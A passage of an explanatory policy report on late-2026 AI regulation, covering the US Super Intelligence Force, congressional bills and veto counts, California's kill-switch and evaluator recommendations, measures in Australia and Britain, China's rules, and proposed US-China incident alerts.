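The US Super Intelligence Force is to recommend a federal role. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, which makes Leicht's concern about intelligence agencies less hypothetical. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief. VOA notes that it has no regulatory power. It is expected to review systems for reporting security breaches and other incidents, which could at least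 produce a common federal definition of them.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, but its revised version adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

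Congress would find it difficult to pass any of them over the president's veto. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, but 11 to reach the 67 that override a veto. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House, where an override would take up to 31 Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections, incident reporting and kill switches might attract that much support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

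California may act sooner. Besides the cap on computing, its recommendations include emergency shutdown orders, independent evaluators at every major company, and kill switches that a company's own models can't disable. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to carry out the recommendations. Wiblin argues that the state is well placed to regulate developers because they could not move all their researchers elsewhere within months. He also reports that the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

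Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate binding duties for frontier AI companies, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, under a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet set thresholds or a starting date. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the law, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop a model. The government can reject the findings, which come from a House of Commons committee.

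China still regulates AI through layers of administrative rules rather than one comprehensive law, although the State Council wants faster legislative work. It was unclear from VOA's October account which agencies would run the monitoring and emergency systems that the leadership had called for. Regulators would also start with little public evidence about the safety of models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 Chinese model releases from 2021 to September 2026 and found published, model-specific safety results for only about 31 of them (3.6 percent). Companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

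Axios reported that the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September, after Trump met Xi. American officials have proposed that each government alert the other to serious incidents, such as cyberattacks by autonomous systems or unexpected behaviour by a model. By mid-October the two countries had announced no detailed agreement, and each worried that sharing information could expose its technical weaknesses or intelligence methods. Alerts could be limited to the time of an incident and the systems at risk, which would reveal little. A treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, would require each country to let foreign inspectors check what is being trained in its largest data centers.
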